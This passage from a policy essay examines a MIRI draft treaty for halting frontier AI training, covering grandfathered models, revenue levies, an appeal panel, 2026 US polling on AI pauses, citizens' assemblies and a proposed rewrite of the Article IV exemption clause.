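Applying the same limits to old and new models would remove the advantage that grandfathering gives incumbents, but it would also take useful models away from their customers. Applying the same tests to both would be less disruptive. Read literally, Article XIII of the MIRI draft lets the technical body require evaluations only of models that developers train within the agreement's limits. The body could therefore test a newcomer's small model but has no express power under that article to test an incumbent's much larger model already on sale. Extending the article to every model on monitored chips would add little burden and make the halt safer.

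Drafters could go further and give each large old model a three-year licence, renewable if the model passed review. That would be unfair in another way, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers could have to stop using it, while copies of a published model would stay in use whatever officials decided.

Owners of large AI models could share their gains during a halt by paying a levy or reserving computing time for countries that had given up training their own. A 2% levy on $100 billion of annual AI revenue would raise $2 billion a year. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar arrangement for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia was withholding bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Under a framework that member states adopted in 2011, companies that use the WHO's influenza network pay $28 million a year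 between them, and vaccine makers promise to reserve some of their output for the WHO in a pandemic.

However, governments that received the money would gain from the incumbents' high profits and might resist ending the halt. Sharing access to the best models would also give more people the chance to misuse them. And a country with a generous allowance would still have no vote on the rules.

### An appeal that the great powers can't block

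Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council handles disputes that governments can't settle between themselves. If an American inspector turned away a Brazilian university, Brazil would have to complain to the United States and China. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the article, encourages members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft has no equivalent.

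A powerful state can also disable an appeal body it dislikes. Filling a vacancy on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body required every member's agreement. The United States blocked appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals.

The UN Security Council has accepted a stronger safeguard in a security matter. In 2009, after European judges objected that people on its Al-Qaida sanctions list had no fair way to challenge their listing, it created an independent ombudsperson. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers it to the full council. Although a permanent member could still block a removal by referring the case to the council and vetoing it there, dozens of people have come off the list.

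An appeal panel for a halt could work in much the same way, except that its decisions could not be sent back to a body where the great powers hold vetoes. The panel might wrongly approve a run that leads to ASI, which could do much more harm than a mistake about one person's bank account. Keeping the run stopped during the appeal reduces this danger, but the applicant bears any losses from the delay.

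### What polls can and cannot settle

American pollsters asked about halting AI repeatedly in 2026, and the results depended heavily on the question. The most useful comparison is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which compares voters' responses to the same ban when it was set against two different alternatives. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports one that Public First ran for Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers the network's poll with YouGov.

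| Pollster and month | US sample | Choice or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Ban more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% ban, 66% safety measures |
| Data for Progress, September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
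| Public First, September | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | Stop AI development or slow it | Very few would stop it completely; people preferred slowing it |

The AI Policy Institute concludes that support for a ban is mainly a rejection of having no rules. That is plausible, but the survey's wording also favoured guardrails. According to the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), respondents read that the required guardrails would have to stop people from making biological weapons with AI and keep AI under human control. A respondent who believed such guardrails would work had little reason to choose a ban. MIRI's argument for a halt is that nobody knows how to build such guardrails. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can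 control it, which is close to a conditional halt.

The Politico question, as Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) paraphrases it, combined two opinions, so people who chose a pause were also agreeing that AI is already advanced enough. Someone who wanted much better medical AI but feared ASI had no good answer. Even so, between 45% and 51% chose the pause in each of six Western countries, with samples of more than 2,000 people each, so the caution isn't only American.

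These surveys are decent evidence that many people would accept some kind of halt. They don't measure opinion on whether the cap should be 10<sup>24</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, whether China should have a veto, which research should become a crime or when a member may bomb a data centre. The closest question in the AI Policy Institute's survey was about shared international safety standards and included a warning that these might give foreign governments influence over American companies. Support was 55%, well below the 82% for proving control first. Balara (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured careful development but disagreed about who should regulate it.

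### Citizens' assemblies

An assembly of randomly chosen citizens can study a clause before voting on it, unlike poll respondents. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a body of 99 members chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Sixty-four percent of members recommended allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. Organized deliberation about AI has mostly covered narrower questions. In 2023, for example, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how chatbots should behave.

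In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of governments and AI laboratories, to influence the pace of AI development. This independence would be an advantage over the council in the MIRI draft, but governments control the inspectors and the courts, so the assembly's decisions would bind nobody unless states agreed to obey them.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests that a council of 100 Americans choose among ready-made sets of principles for AI models after a three-month briefing. A similar body could choose between complete packages for a halt, each with its own forecast, accepted level of risk and exemptions. Its members wouldn't have to calculate a FLOP limit, but whoever wrote the packages and the briefing would have a lot of influence over the choice.

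The main drawback of an assembly is that it takes time. About a year and a half passed between the Irish assembly's first meeting and the referendum. If AI methods improve threefold a year, a fixed compute cap would become about five times looser over that period. Governments worried about an imminent catastrophe could convene the assembly after setting a strict temporary cap, but people whose projects had stopped would then be waiting for a decision they had no say in.

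### Rewriting the carve-out clause

Paragraph 4 of Article IV shows how several of these remedies could fit together. In the MIRI draft, it lets the technical body exempt safety tests, self-driving cars, medical projects and whatever else the Director-General considers safe. The paragraph requires no published evidence or reasons and sets no end date, and either council member can veto the decision. A fairer version might read:

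1. Any member state may nominate a training run in its territory for an exemption from the limits in this article.
2. Assessors with no financial interest in the run estimate how much it would raise the probability of ASI. They publish the estimate as a range and record any dissent.
3. The technical body may grant the exemption only if the top of that range is below a ceiling that a conference of all members has published. The run must also serve health, safety or another purpose on the conference's list, and no smaller run, or existing model available on fair terms, must be able to serve that purpose.
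4. The technical body publishes its decision within 60 days of the nomination, with the benefits and risks it counted and the weight it gave them. It may withhold details that would help someone to train dangerous AI, but must show them to the appeal panel.
5. The exemption names the run, its maximum FLOP and the permitted uses of the model. It expires after two years unless the technical body renews it on new evidence. On expiry, the holder stops using the model and surrenders every copy.
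6. A member of the Executive Council may suspend an exemption for 90 days by publishing a safety reason. The suspension then lapses unless the appeal panel upholds it.
7. The applicant or any member state may appeal to five people drawn by lot from a list that all members elect, excluding nationals of council members. The run stays stopped during the appeal, which may last no longer than 60 days.

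Clause 5 covers use because, unlike a yearly allowance of CFCs, a trained model remains usable after the permission to train it ends. Clause 3 mentions fair terms because a test based only on whether a substitute exists would favour incumbents. Officials could reject a newcomer because an incumbent's old model did the same job, and let the incumbent charge whatever it liked.

The new version is slower. The process could take about seven months if a council member suspended an exemption and someone then appealed. A hostile government could use an appeal to delay a rival's vaccine research for two of those months. The new version may also be less safe, because a great power that rightly thought a run was dangerous couldn't stop it permanently without persuading the panel. Drafters who worried more about that than about unfair refusals could make a suspension permanent unless the panel overturned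 it.

Several value judgements remain. The text assumes that preventing ASI justifies a halt and that exemptions should start from a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It counts only ASI as a danger, so a larger successor to the DNA model Evo 2 could be allowed even if it made designing a pathogen easier. Adding pandemics to clause 2 might stop that model, along with the medical research that depends on it. Using the top of the assessors' range is also a value judgement, one that favours caution. If they could only narrow the risk to between 0.001% and 10%, the 10% figure would block the run under almost any ceiling.

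The list of purposes would still rank some people's projects above others', and a university whose government refused to nominate it would have no recourse. The United States and China might also refuse to join, because they would have to accept a 90-day suspension in place of a permanent veto and let a conference of all members set the ceiling on risk.
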